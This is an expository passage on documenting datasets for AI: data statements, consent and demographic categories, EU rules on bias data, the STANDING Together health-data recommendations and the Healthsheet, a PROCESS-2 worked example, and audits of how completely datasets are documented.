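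Consent matters even when a writer publishes only totals. Bender and Friedman suggested asking annotators and language users for permission to collect and publish their details. Permission means more if people can see the exact table before they agree, because the only South Asian annotator can't know from "we will publish demographic information" that she will have a row to herself. People also need to be able to refuse without losing the work.

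Some speech datasets include especially sensitive details about speakers. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues give the example of recordings that come with scores from a test of mental decline, or with a speaker's surgical history. They recommend that curators get consent to release this information as well as the recording.

### Disputes over the categories

Demographic categories may not carry over from one country to another. The schema's "race/ethnicity" category was a poor fit for Kumar and colleagues' annotators in India, whose profiles list religion and regional community instead. The profiles omit caste, although the annotators were labelling comments for caste bias.

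Goldzycher and colleagues faced a related problem when they defined hate speech. Their annotators at first disagreed about whether migrants from countries such as France and the United States were a protected group. The final guidelines protect only migrant groups with a history of discrimination in German-speaking countries, so a list of protected groups from elsewhere would not have worked.

Version 3 addresses this by using local categories that the community itself defines. It also includes the dates of collection and labelling, because the meaning of a category can change. Local categories make data statements harder to compare, and Bender and Friedman had hoped that researchers would compare them to find groups with no data. Writers can sometimes add a broader category beside the local one, but caste, for example, has no close equivalent on a US census form. Where local detail and comparability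 conflict, local categories seem the better choice, because the main reader is deciding whether a dataset suits a particular population and needs to know about the differences that matter there.

Gender categories can also leave people out. Only 3% of the speech datasets that Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues reviewed included non-binary speakers. If a form offers only "male" and "female", readers can't tell from the totals whether non-binary people were absent or had to pick one of the two.

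A more practical objection is that the language user field looks pointless for much of modern AI, because the writers of scraped text are usually unknown. Planning can solve part of the problem. Bender and Friedman point to a 2016 tweet collection for which Derczynski and colleagues sampled different places and times, then hired crowdworkers from the same places as the people who posted to label the tweets.

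Nobody could collect demographic information about everyone who wrote billions of web pages. A data statement for a collection that large might describe the main sources, cite any surveys of their users, and mark the rest as unknown. Researchers can also study the language itself, as Dodge and colleagues did when they estimated how much African American English C4's filters had removed. Dialect only roughly indicates who wrote a page, but it's closer than demographic information to what a language system has to handle.

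### What Deaf and Indigenous communities added

McMillan-Major and Bender advise curators to consult the community about demographic categories early, before they design a form. Many curators assume instead that permission from each individual lets them decide the categories and the terms of use themselves. The different approach in version 3 came from McMillan-Major's research on guidelines from Deaf and Indigenous communities. (Capitalized, "Deaf" usually refers to people who share a signed language and culture.) McMillan-Major and Bender define a community by its relationships and let its members say who belongs.

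Writers of a data statement should use the name that a community prefers for its language, and check the draft for descriptions that might belittle the community. They should publish the statement in the languages of the dataset as well as in a more widely used one, so that the people it describes can read it and object to mistakes.

Privacy is harder to protect in signed-language datasets, because curators often can't blur a signer's face without losing part of the language. Reporting demographic information as totals in a data statement does little to protect the privacy of a person whose face is in the dataset. If signers haven't agreed to public release, McMillan-Major and Bender suggest other protections, such as limiting who can access the videos.

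They also point curators to tools that communities have developed or can use. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, wrote a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. Traditional Knowledge Labels, from the organisation Local Contexts, let Indigenous communities state how others may use their cultural material. If a community has its own ethics review, curators should record whether they took part and what the outcome was. Version 3 also recommends giving people a way to have their data removed.

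This approach works best when a community has recognised representatives. People who tweeted about an Australian cooking programme, for example, have none, and members of any community may disagree about how to describe it. Curators still choose whom to consult, so a data statement that reports a community's approval of the categories is more useful if it also records who was asked and how.

### Whose demographics apply to synthetic text

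Synthetic text comes from a program, which has no age or first language but reproduces patterns from its training data. If a dataset consists entirely of synthetic text, McMillan-Major and Bender therefore ask for the demographics of the people whose language trained the program, where that information is available. They apply the same rule to automatic labels. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues similarly warn that speech transcripts made by software can pass the software's biases on to a new dataset.

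When a dataset contains text generated by a large language model trained on much of the web, the demographics of the people who wrote the training text will usually be unknown. Even a full account of them would leave out other influences on the generated text, such as the person who wrote the instructions. A developer might ask a model to write like an elderly Scottish farmer, but the results aren't evidence of how elderly Scottish farmers write. Recording the imitated character as the language user would make the dataset look more representative than it is.

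Many datasets, such as GAHD, are only partly synthetic. GAHD's annotators wrote some of its sentences, so they are also the language users for those sentences. Other sentences came from German news sites, and Goldzycher and colleagues assume that their writers were mostly journalists. Another 3,996 were English examples that Google Translate turned into German and the annotators checked.

For the translated sentences, Goldzycher and colleagues refer readers to the data statement of the English dataset. That statement describes who wrote the originals, but a translation program produced the German wording. Some of this wording is unusual because the program left certain English slurs untranslated. The annotators accepted these slurs because German speakers use them too.

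A writer could handle such cases by describing each part separately. For machine-made text, the entry would state which program and version produced it, who wrote the instructions or original sentences, and who checked the results. Readers would then know something about the text's origins even when the people in the program's training data are unknown.

### What EU law allows

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts how curators can collect some of this information. It prohibits organisations from using "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies, such as a person's explicit consent. These categories include racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, political opinions, health and sexual orientation. Among the attributes in a data statement, race or ethnicity is a special category, and disordered speech will usually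 count as health data. Age, gender, first language and income are not special categories, but the GDPR's ordinary rules still cover them.

The EU's AI Act contains a further exception for finding and correcting bias. It originally covered only providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning the companies that develop AI for sensitive uses such as hiring. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended it to providers of other AI systems and models, and to deployers, the organisations that use AI systems. The reason given in its preamble is that harmful bias can also come from a deployer's actions or from systems outside the high-risk group, such as some tools that score applications for public permits.

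EU governments gave their final approval on 29 June, as reported in EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The regulation appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later. In December 2026, the rule is therefore the one in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, which reproduces the amended text. An organisation may use special-category data for this purpose only where strictly necessary, and only if it meets all of these conditions:

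- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The organisation limits reuse and applies strong security, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation keeps a record of that access.
- No other party receives the data or can see it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or at the end of the retention period if that comes sooner.
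- Its records explain why it needed the data and why nothing else would do.

For the newly included organisations, the bias must also be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Article 4a allows but does not require them to look for bias. The final text keeps the "strictly necessary" test and robust safeguards, as the EU's data protection authorities had recommended in January 2026, according to the National Law Review.

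Suppose a hospital in Lyon suspects that its speech recogniser makes more mistakes with patients of North African origin. If the hospital can't measure the difference using anonymised recordings, Article 4a may allow it to use patients' ethnic origin. It would have to keep the records to itself and delete them afterwards, but it could publish the error rates for each group, provided they didn't identify anyone.

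Article 4a is much less help to someone writing a data statement. It covers organisations that provide or deploy AI, and a university team that collects interviews may do neither. It also forbids passing the data on, so a team can't rely on it to release a dataset with each speaker's ethnicity attached. Such a team would normally need explicit consent or another GDPR exception, such as the one for research. The GDPR doesn't apply to totals that can't identify anybody, but "1 South Asian" in a small, closely described group might identify someone.

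The rules may change again, because a separate proposal would amend the GDPR itself. EU governments settled their position on the proposal on 21 October 2026, according to *Digitaler Omnibus* (Rudl and Turki, 2026), a series of reports by the German news site netzpolitik.org. In mid-November, the series still described the GDPR changes as planned.

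## Expert consensus on what medical datasets should record

Medical datasets raise the same questions about selection and demographics as language datasets. They also depend on instruments and diagnoses, which may be less accurate for some patients than for others. STANDING Together (Standards for Data Diversity, Inclusivity and Generalisability), an international project run from Birmingham in England, sought expert agreement on what curators should record. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) presents the project's 29 recommendations, 18 for people who create health datasets and 11 for people who use them to develop or test AI.

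### How the project reached agreement

The project began in December 2021 with a search for existing guidance. Arora, Alderman and colleagues searched more than 10,000 records and found only 30 relevant publications, 28 of them from 2018 or later (*The value of standards for health datasets in artificial intelligence-based applications*, 2023). Twenty-four of the 30 discussed groups at risk of harm, but there was little agreement about which groups were most at risk or how to protect them.

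Arora and colleagues also surveyed 20 people with a stake in medical AI. They wanted standards but disagreed about who should enforce them and whether to rate datasets for diversity. One objected that a rating would make some datasets look "better" than others, even though the right mix of patients depends on where a system will be used.

The researchers turned this material into 30 draft recommendations and put them through a Delphi study, in which experts answer a series of questionnaires and the organisers revise the text between rounds. Participants rated each item on a five-point scale from "definitely exclude" to "definitely include" and could add comments. A two-day meeting then settled the final list.

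| Stage | Voters | What they voted on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online round 1, autumn 2022 | 194 | 30 draft items | All stayed |
| Online round 2, late 2022 | 106 | The same items, some with new wording | All stayed |
| Online round 3, spring 2023 | 71 | One new item from a public consultation | It stayed |
| Meeting in Birmingham, June 2023 | 26 | Every item, after discussion | Three removed, one added |

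Items needed much less support to survive the online rounds than the meeting. Online, an item dropped out only if at least 75% of voters wanted to exclude it. Every item survived, but this is little evidence of consensus, because an item would have survived even if 74% of voters had wanted to exclude it. At the meeting, an item needed at least 70% of the votes to stay, which is 19 of 26 if nobody abstained. If 10% or more abstained, the group had to discuss the item again. Seven of the 26 voters belonged to the project's own working group or patient committee.

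Alderman and colleagues count 194 Delphi participants from 25 countries. Laws and Cockburn (2025), in *Data Fit for Health Equity*, say that more than 350 people from 58 countries took part in the voting, but those totals include other kinds of participation, such as interviews and reading the drafts on the project's website.

### What a consensus can show

Data scientists, health professionals, patients, regulators and journal editors took part, so the result is fairly good evidence that people with different interests can understand and accept the same list. They also had several chances to point out gaps, and the public consultation led to one new item.

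But the participants voted on the wording of recommendations, not on documents written by following them, so their votes aren't evidence for any step in the chain from documentation to fairer AI systems. Turnout also fell by 45% between the first two rounds, and some of those who left may have been the least convinced. Alderman and colleagues acknowledge that tired respondents may have accepted items without much thought, and that working mainly online and in English excluded some people.

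The project also reached agreement partly by leaving difficult choices to curators. It was originally funded for work on racial and ethnic bias, but the researchers broadened the scope to "relevant attributes", meaning any characteristics that may be associated with health outcomes, which could include income, disability, pregnancy or caste. There is no compulsory list because, as Laws and Cockburn explain, categories such as race depend heavily on culture. There is no minimum share for any group either. Curators in different countries could therefore follow the recommendations and still produce records that are hard to compare, which is also a drawback of the local categories in version 3 of the data statement.

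### What curators should record

STANDING Together's *Recommendations for Diversity, Inclusivity, and Generalisability in Artificial Intelligence Health Technologies* gives the agreed wording in seven pages, and Alderman and colleagues explain each item at length.

Four of the 18 documentation recommendations concern the dataset's purpose and origin. Curators should write a summary in plain language, identify the dataset and its terms of access, and explain why they created it, who funded it and which uses to avoid. They should also describe where the data came from, such as hospital visits, a clinical trial or a phone app, and what people were told about the use of their data. Datasets about the same disease can differ by origin. A trial's entry rules may exclude many ordinary patients, but its staff may record ethnicity more completely than a busy hospital does.

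One recommendation is that curators explain how they selected records and how this may have affected the mix of patients. For example, a sample from large city hospitals may leave out people in remote areas. Curators who combined several datasets should also explain how they reconciled the categories, since merging several countries' ethnic groups into one broad group can hide differences between them.

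Another covers changes over time, which Alderman and colleagues call data shifts. Populations age, hospitals adopt new tests, and treatments improve. After a successful vaccination campaign, for instance, deaths from an infection may fall sharply. A model trained on earlier records would then overestimate the risk to new patients. A developer who knew the dates of the records and the campaign could anticipate the problem.

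Two recommendations cover the groups in the dataset. Curators should list the groups present, explain the categories, and say which groups are missing and why. A collection of children's X-rays has no adults by design, whereas a trial may have few people with impaired mobility because they couldn't get to the clinic. Curators should also identify groups at risk of worse health for social reasons, such as refugees or members of a marginalised caste. They should provide data on relevant attributes, using totals where individual details could identify or endanger someone.

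A separate item covers where those attributes came from. As in a data statement, curators should say whether patients reported them. They should also report how many entries are "unknown", "other" or "prefer not to say". Even a familiar heading such as "sex" can be unclear. One expert whom Rostamzadeh and colleagues interviewed for the Healthsheet had to ask data providers whether it meant sex at birth or the gender patients identified with.

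Curators should report how much data is missing, why, and whether the amount differs between groups. For example, if poorer patients miss more hospital appointments because they can't afford the journey, they will have fewer test results, and a model may learn to treat a missing test as a sign of good health. Curators should also say whether they filled gaps with estimates.

Five more items cover other sources of bias: general limitations, changes to the data (including the use of synthetic data), faulty measurement, exclusion during collection, and labelling. Labels need particular care because developers often treat them as the truth. Alderman and colleagues describe an algorithm that allocated extra care using patients' past healthcare costs as a measure of their medical needs. The health system had provided too few resources for Black patients, so the algorithm underestimated how ill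 they were. A curator whose dataset includes costs can warn readers against using them to measure need.

The last three recommendations are about governance. Curators should describe the laws they followed, the approvals they obtained, how they protected identities and, where relevant, how they respected a community's right to control its data. They should explain what part patients and the public played and whether contributors heard about the findings. If anyone has formally assessed the dataset for bias or social impact, curators should include the results.

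### Why a pulse oximeter's error is hard to detect

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and shines light through it to estimate the blood's oxygen level. In explaining the item on measurement, Alderman and colleagues cite evidence that these devices overestimate oxygen levels in people with darker skin.

Here is an invented example of how the error could spread. A hospital gives patients extra oxygen when their oxygen reading falls below 92%. Two patients have a true level of 90%, but the device reads 90% for the patient with lighter skin and 93% for the patient with darker skin, so only the first gets extra oxygen. A program trained on the hospital's records to predict who needs extra oxygen then learns that patients like the second usually don't need it.

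An ordinary test wouldn't reveal the mistake if its data came from the same devices, because the program's wrong answer about the second patient would match the hospital's record and count as correct. The program might appear equally accurate for both groups. Including more patients with darker skin wouldn't help either, because their readings would have the same error. Arora and colleagues, writing about misdiagnosis, also point out that a dataset can include a group in the right proportion and still have wrong data about its members.

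Good documentation would name the device, describe the known error, and say whether the dataset includes oxygen levels from blood samples, which a developer could compare with the device's readings. The developer would also need a record of patients' skin colour to check whether the error differs with it. Ethnicity is only a rough substitute, since skin colour varies widely within ethnic groups.

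### What data users should do with the information

The 11 companion recommendations are for people who build or evaluate medical AI. They cover later steps in the chain of effect, when someone reads the documentation and acts on it.

Data users should have documentation for every dataset they use. Before testing a system, they should also decide which groups may be at particular risk from how it will be used. Laws and Cockburn discuss a tool to detect when a pregnant woman's condition is worsening. Its developers might review studies of maternal deaths, talk to midwives, and consult women who have had serious complications. They might conclude, for example, that they need to test the tool separately on women who have recently arrived in the country.

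They should then justify their choice of data and say whether any of these groups are poorly represented. They should report how well the system works overall and for each group, look for problems in groups they hadn't thought of, and say how certain the results are. For example, if the system misses 2 of 20 emergencies in one group, the measured miss rate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 32%.

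Developers should also report any use of relevant attributes, including indirect use. In the United States, for instance, a model that isn't given a patient's race may still get much of the same information from insurance status. If developers adjust a system to change its performance for certain groups, they should explain how and why. Alderman and colleagues do not endorse such adjustments, because researchers still disagree about whether they are valid.

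Other items cover the limitations of the data, any mismatch between the dataset's purpose and the system's, and the findings of earlier assessments. Finally, developers should state any remaining risks to patients and plan how to monitor and reduce them. The recommendations set no level of unequal performance at which developers must withdraw a system. A developer could follow all 11 and still release a tool that works worse for one group, though regulators and hospitals would at least know about it.

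### What the Healthsheet adds to the datasheet

STANDING Together doesn't prescribe a layout for documentation, but Alderman and colleagues suggest that curators consider the datasheet or the Healthsheet. Many of the 18 documentation items are based on these two formats. Two of the Healthsheet's creators, Negar Rostamzadeh and Katherine Heller, also worked on STANDING Together, so the similarity between the Healthsheet and the STANDING Together items isn't independent evidence that either is right.

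Rostamzadeh and colleagues based their draft on the original datasheet and a review of research on medical AI. They sent it to their 21 experts, who included clinicians, lawyers and engineers, at least three days before interviewing them. The experts most often complained that information about datasets was scattered or missing, that labels depended on personal judgment, and that it was unclear who had been eligible to take part. Machine learning researchers tended to bring up dataset versions, while clinicians more often mentioned recruitment and device calibration.

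The team added questions on six main subjects:

- **Versions:** what changed between releases, and whether the new release has more patients or more data about the same ones.
- **Accessibility:** which languages the researchers used with patients, and whether someone with a tremor, for example, could use the study's app.
- **Demographics:** who assigned each category, whether patients agreed to its use, and whether they can correct it.
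- **Devices:** the make and model of equipment such as scanners and heart-rate monitors.
- **Labels:** the definition used, the labellers' demographics and pay, how many people labelled each case and how often they agreed.
- **Confounding factors:** whether two things in the data occur together in a way that could mislead a model.

The last of these can ruin a medical dataset. If a hospital scans all its healthy volunteers on one machine and all its patients on another, a model can score very well by recognising which machine produced the scan. It would fail at a hospital with only one scanner. The original datasheet includes a question about errors and noise in the data, but a curator could answer it without thinking of this problem, because each scan may be clear.

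The questions about definitions matter because medical labels are less objective than they may look. One interviewee pointed out that a heart attack could be defined by a blood test or by symptoms, and that the choice can leave out women and people from ethnic minorities. Rostamzadeh and colleagues also note that the most widely used disability scale for multiple sclerosis originated in research on men whom the US Army treated in hospital during the Second World War.

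The experts disagreed about whether to ask for the demographics of the research team. Supporters thought that a team's makeup could influence which diseases it studied. Sickle cell disease mainly affects Black people and receives much less research funding than cystic fibrosis, which mainly affects white people and is similarly severe. One critic replied that a team's demographics might help explain why it had created a dataset but would help little in understanding the data. The researchers kept the question and added one about the team's expertise, which is probably more useful to someone deciding whether to trust the labels.

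They then tried the Healthsheet on three public datasets: intensive-care records known as MIMIC-III, clinical trial data on multiple sclerosis, and results from Floodlight, a smartphone app for people with the same disease. They had to search websites, papers, code repositories and news articles for answers. For Floodlight, they could only assume that the drug company Roche had paid for the work. They found it especially hard to learn how staff had obtained each measurement, even for MIMIC-III, which was among the best documented.

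Rostamzadeh and colleagues hadn't created any of the three datasets, so the trial mainly shows how hard it is for outsiders to find this information. The original curators might have answered many of the questions from memory. The researchers still found details that could affect a model. MIMIC-III, for example, combines data collected from two bedside monitoring systems between 2001 and 2012. A developer who didn't know this might mistake a difference between the systems for a change in the patients.

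### Adapting a data statement to medical data

A data statement can record much of the same information if it describes the patient instead of the language user, the clinician who makes or confirms a diagnosis instead of the annotator, and the care setting instead of the speech situation.

The language user in a medical dataset is not always the patient. A patient who describes a picture aloud is the language user, but in a clinical note the doctor is the language user and the patient is the subject. A data statement for clinical notes should describe both, since the wording reflects the doctor's habits and the medical facts concern the patient. Similarly, a speech dataset may have both transcribers and diagnosing clinicians, whose mistakes affect different parts of the data.

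"Language varieties" has no real counterpart in a set of X-rays or blood tests. The language in which patients received care may still be worth recording, because people who couldn't read the consent form may be missing from the dataset.

Some medical topics have no field of their own in a data statement. These include changes in medical practice during collection, differences between groups in missing data, groups at risk of worse health, confounding factors, and the role of patients in designing the dataset. A writer could put them under "limitations" or "other", but might not think to do so. (Researchers have also compared the STANDING Together items with existing documentation formats more systematically.)

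### A worked example: PROCESS-2

*PROCESS-2* (Pahar, Illingworth and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of speech from 400 people in the United Kingdom. Of these, 200 are healthy, 50 have dementia, and 150 have mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory or thinking that sometimes leads to dementia. A virtual character on a screen asked them to name as many animals as they could in a minute, list words beginning with "P", and describe a picture. Researchers can use the roughly 21 hours of recordings to develop software that detects early signs of dementia from speech.

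The paper contains much of what a data statement would need, though it isn't one itself. The table compares it with the 17 fields of version 3. Approved researchers also receive documentation with the recordings, and this may fill some of the gaps.

| Data statement field | Medical equivalent | In the PROCESS-2 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Name, version and creators | Reported |
| Executive summary | Plain-language summary | Partly reported: the abstract gives the size and tasks, but not the language or country |
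| Curation rationale | Purpose, recruitment and entry criteria | Partly reported: no account of how the team arrived at these 400 people |
| Documentation for source datasets | Earlier datasets included | Partly reported: it extends a 197-person dataset, but the overlap is unclear |
| Language varieties | Language of the assessment | Partly reported: British English, but no dialects or accents |
| Language user demographic | Patient demographic | Partly reported: age and self-reported gender, but not ethnicity, first language or education |
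| Annotator demographic | Diagnosing clinicians and transcribers | Partly reported: their roles, but not their numbers or demographics |
| Linguistic situation and text characteristics | Care setting and tasks | Partly reported: homes, clinics and community sites, but no dates |
| Preprocessing and data formatting | Changes to the recordings | Reported |
| Capture quality | Devices and measurement problems | Reported: types of device, and noise levels by diagnosis |
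| Limitations | Known gaps and biases | Reported: mainly English-speaking patients from UK memory clinics |
| Metadata | Diagnostic and labelling guidelines | Partly reported: a national guideline for diagnosis, but no transcription rules or agreement scores |
| Disclosure and ethical review | Funding, consent and approval | Reported |
| Distribution | Access and permitted use | Reported: approved researchers only, with no commercial use |
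| Maintenance | Updates and withdrawals | Partly reported: numbered versions, but no way to withdraw a recording |
| Other | For example, patients' role in the design | Absent |
| Glossary | Definitions of clinical terms | Absent as a separate list |

Six fields are reported, nine are partly reported and two are absent, but this count is a poor measure of how serious the gaps are. A missing glossary is a minor inconvenience, whereas the missing details about patients could hide a large difference in how well software works for different groups of patients. Readers learn that participants could choose between virtual characters of different ethnicities, but not what ethnicity the participants were.

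First language may be the most serious omission. A separate study, *False positive bias in AI-powered speech-based cognitive screening for multilingual English speakers* (Pahar, Illingworth and colleagues, 2026), tested software on recordings of healthy people from the same assessment platform. The software wrongly classified 33% of multilingual speakers as impaired, compared with 13% of people who spoke only English. Language may not explain the whole difference, because some multilingual participants took the test in community centres with background noise or a helper. But the gap is large enough that developers should check for it. They can't do so with the PROCESS-2 metadata, which include only an identifier, diagnosis, age, gender, any available score on a standard memory and thinking test, and whether the recording is for training or testing.

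The separate study also shows how the language of an assessment can exclude people. None of the multilingual people with cognitive impairment whom the researchers encountered knew enough English to complete it, so the study could measure false alarms among multilingual speakers but not how often the software missed dementia among them. PROCESS-2 also excluded people whose English was insufficient for the assessment, and it did not report how many.

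The curation rationale also has a gap. The separate study included 1,189 healthy people from the platform, but PROCESS-2 has exactly 200, and the paper doesn't explain how the team chose them. The team may have matched them to the patients by age, taken the clearest recordings or left out multilingual speakers, and each of these choices would affect what a good test score means.

Pahar and colleagues also state that the balance of healthy and impaired people in PROCESS-2 reflects the true prevalence of impairment in the United Kingdom. But half the participants are impaired, a far higher proportion than among older people in general. The difference matters for screening. Suppose a program correctly flags 80% of impaired people and wrongly flags 20% of healthy ones. In PROCESS-2, 80% of the people it flags would be impaired. If only one person in ten were impaired, that share would fall to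 about 31%.

The memory and thinking scores show how missing data can differ between groups. They are available for 84% of participants with dementia and 72% of those with mild cognitive impairment, but only 12% of healthy participants. The paper reports these percentages, as STANDING Together recommends, but doesn't fully explain them. A developer who trains a program to predict the scores will rely mostly on data from patients, and could easily overlook this if the documentation gave only the overall figure of 174 people.

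The care setting could be a confounding factor. Many of the patients came through memory clinics, while the healthy participants were volunteers. If more patients than volunteers recorded their answers in a clinic, a program could learn to recognise the room's acoustics or a helper's voice instead of signs of dementia. Pahar and colleagues found no significant difference in noise levels between the diagnostic groups, which is reassuring but not conclusive, since equally noisy rooms can still sound different. Adding each session's setting to the metadata would let developers check for this.

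## Audits of what language and general-purpose datasets record

Comparing the PROCESS-2 paper with the 17 fields of a data statement was an audit of one dataset. Researchers have run larger audits of language datasets and of AI datasets in general. These audits test whether anyone records the facts, which is the first step in the chain of effect.

### How an audit works

Auditors choose a sample of datasets, draw up a checklist, and search each dataset's documentation for the items on it. Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, scored each item 1 if they could find the information and 0 if they couldn't, then averaged the scores of the items that applied to the dataset. Their checklist, based mostly on the datasheet, has 39 items, five of which are only for data about people. A dataset of soil samples would have 34 applicable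 items, and would score 50% if its documentation included 17 of them.

An audit's result depends on where the auditors look and how they weight each item. If they read only the dataset's download page, they miss anything that appears only in a research paper. If they give every item the same weight, a chart of how the variables relate to each other counts as much as whether the people in the data consented.

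More basically, a score of 1 means only that the information is there. A false statement about consent scores the same as a true one, and a high score doesn't show that anyone has read the documentation. Rondina and colleagues treat completeness as the first thing to check, because nobody can assess the accuracy of missing information.

### One hundred popular datasets

Rondina and colleagues took 25 popular datasets from each of four public repositories: Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and the UC Irvine Machine Learning Repository. They chose the datasets mainly by downloads or page views and read only the pages that offered the data. By the time their paper first appeared in conference proceedings in 2023, Hugging Face had almost ten times as many datasets as when they collected their sample, so the figures describe fairly old practice.

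Very few datasets scored above 50%, partly because the 39-item checklist includes six items that were missing from all 100 datasets, including the chart of related variables. The differences between items are more informative than the overall scores.

| Subject | Item | Datasets with the information |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Tasks people have already used the data for | 95% |
| Use | Licence and terms of use | 79% |
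| Use | Recommended uses | 62% |
| Use | Uses to avoid | 2% |
| Collection | How the curators collected the data | 53% |
| Collection | When they collected it | 19% |
| Collection | Who did the collecting, and their pay | 8% |
| Processing | Sampling, cleaning and labelling | 39% |
| People in the data | Whether they consented | 5% of the datasets about people |

Someone reading the documentation would find most of what they need to decide whether they can use a dataset, but much less about whom it represents or how it might fail. Information about use wasn't always more common than information about people, though. Warnings about unsuitable uses were among the rarest items in the audit, while between 25% and 64% of datasets about people, depending on the repository, had some information on who produced the data or on their pay.

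A repository's design seems to have a large effect on what its datasets document. All 50 datasets on OpenML and the UC Irvine repository had licence information, compared with 48% of those on Hugging Face and 68% on Kaggle. Every OpenML dataset also had information about missing values, but none of the Hugging Face datasets did. Rondina and colleagues note that information tended to be present where the repository's standard page had a place for it. Some of the high scores may therefore be due more to the page's design than to careful work by the curators.

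Scientific datasets have a similar gap. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) found that, in a sample of papers written to describe such datasets, 3.56% profiled the annotators and 3.91% profiled the people who collected the data. Many of these profiles gave only basic details, such as team members' affiliations and job levels, in the section about the paper's authors, so the percentages overstate how much a reader could learn about the annotators' backgrounds.

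### Dataset cards on Hugging Face

A dataset card is the documentation page for a dataset on Hugging Face. The site offers a template that has five main sections and includes some of the same topics as a data statement, such as the curation rationale and the annotators. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined all 24,065 datasets on the site in March 2023. Of these, 14,011 had a card, but 6,578 of the cards were empty, so only 7,433 datasets (31%) had any text on their card.

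Yang and colleagues used a program to check whether each dataset card had text under the template's exact section titles. Among the cards with text, 86.0% of those for the 100 most downloaded datasets had all five sections, compared with 7.9% of those for datasets with no downloads. A card that gave the same information under different headings would have counted as incomplete.

The cards for popular datasets have a high completion rate, but some of the completed sections are very short. In the top 100 cards, descriptions of the dataset and its structure made up about 70% of the text. The section on social impact, biases and other limitations made up 2.1%, or 21 words in a 1,000-word card. The program can count that section as complete even if it contains nothing useful.

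*The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023), by another team, coded the content of a sample of 321 Hugging Face cards and found the same imbalance. At least some of the expected content describing the dataset appeared in 68% of cards, but only 17% had any of the expected content on its creation and 9% had any on its social impact and limitations. Only 18% recorded who had produced the source data.

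Datasets with a non-empty card received 95.0% of all downloads. Documentation may attract users, but people may also be more willing to document a dataset that is already popular. To investigate further, Yang and colleagues trained a language model to predict downloads from the text of a card. When they deleted the instructions for using the data, the predicted downloads fell by 1.85%. Nobody has tested whether actual downloads would also fall.

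Five people also gave 150 of the cards marks out of 5. Guidance on usage got the lowest average, 1.14. Use scored high in the audit of four repositories, but Rondina and colleagues were measuring something different. They mostly looked for facts such as the licence and earlier uses, whereas usage sections on Hugging Face tend to explain how to download the data and get the most out of it.

### Datasets of human voices

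Voices can reveal people's identity, health and emotions, so their consent matters more than usual. Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues (2025), in *TEDI*, audited 114 datasets containing human voices, in videos as well as speech recordings. Most had more than ten citations, though the researchers added some recent and widely used ones that didn't. Unlike Rondina and colleagues, they read research papers, datasheets and websites, so they were more likely to find what the creators had written.

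Hutiri and colleagues' framework has 143 questions, such as whether the documentation mentions that people gave consent. An auditor can answer "not applicable", "no", "yes" or "yes with evidence". For this audit they grouped the questions into categories and gave a dataset credit for a whole category if any one answer was "yes". Consent has nine questions, so a dataset could get credit for it with a single "yes" among them. They describe the results as the most optimistic view of the documentation, and they stress that a "yes" doesn't mean a dataset meets the ethical standard.

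The gaps were large even with such generous scoring. Nearly all the datasets had information about how well they worked for their intended tasks, and most had something about where the data came from. Ownership and licensing was the only ethical category with information for more than half the datasets, and naming a licence was enough to get credit. Documentation for datasets scraped from the web or derived from older datasets almost never covered consent or privacy.

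Datasets were more likely to include information about whom they represented if their creators had dealt with people directly. More than half of the datasets collected in person had some, as did just under half of the crowdsourced ones. But in-person collections tended to be small, and scraping was the main method for datasets with more than 1,000 hours of recordings. Developers who need very large datasets are therefore likely to know less about the speakers than developers who can use smaller ones.

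In *Right the Docs*, Reid and Williams (2023) examined documentation for nine voice datasets and interviewed 13 practitioners. They chose the datasets for their different purposes and origins, so the study can't show how common any problem is. The documents described speakers and recordings so differently that developers couldn't readily compare datasets, a problem a completeness score would miss. A fixed list of fields, like the data statement's, is meant to solve this problem, but it can do so only if enough people use it.

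### How many language researchers write data statements

Nobody appears to have published a count of the data statements in language-research papers since 2018. The University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab (2021), which published the guide to version 2, reported "significant interest and uptake" in the first two years. In 2024, McMillan-Major and colleagues were still trying to "catalyze community uptake" and listed further study of that uptake as future work.

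Citations of the 2018 paper are a poor measure of how many datasets have data statements, since a paper can cite it as earlier work on documentation, as Yang and colleagues do. Searching papers for the phrase "data statement" would also pick up discussions of the format and miss statements under other headings. A proper count would require sampling papers that introduce datasets, checking them for the fields themselves, and deciding how many fields a description must include to qualify.

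*Who Annotates in NLP*, published in June 2026, comes closest to measuring adoption and covers one group of facts that a data statement should contain. The researchers searched the titles and abstracts of papers from major language-research conferences and a journal for 34 terms such as "crowdworker" and "human evaluation". They used Google's language model Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers. On a separate set of 41 papers, the model's answers matched the researchers' final answers about as well as the human annotators' answers had matched each other.

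For 90.4% of the tasks, the papers described how annotators were recruited, and for 86.5% they described the annotators' expertise. They reported how well annotators knew the language they were labelling for only 24.0% of tasks, and what training they had received for only 18.7%. The rates might be lower across all language research, because the search favoured papers that explicitly mentioned human annotation. It also left out a major conference on language resources, where reporting habits may be different.

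In one of Bender and Friedman's scenarios for the future of their format, data statements were routine by 2022. These figures are a rough check on that scenario. A full statement gives the annotators' native language, which would normally tell readers something about their proficiency. If such statements had become routine, the 24.0% should be much higher.

The comparison is inexact because the figure is an average over eight years, and many of the tasks involved judging a system's output rather than building a dataset. Writers who put "unknown" for native language might also have been counted as not reporting it. Still, the figure strongly suggests that full data statements are not the norm in the field.

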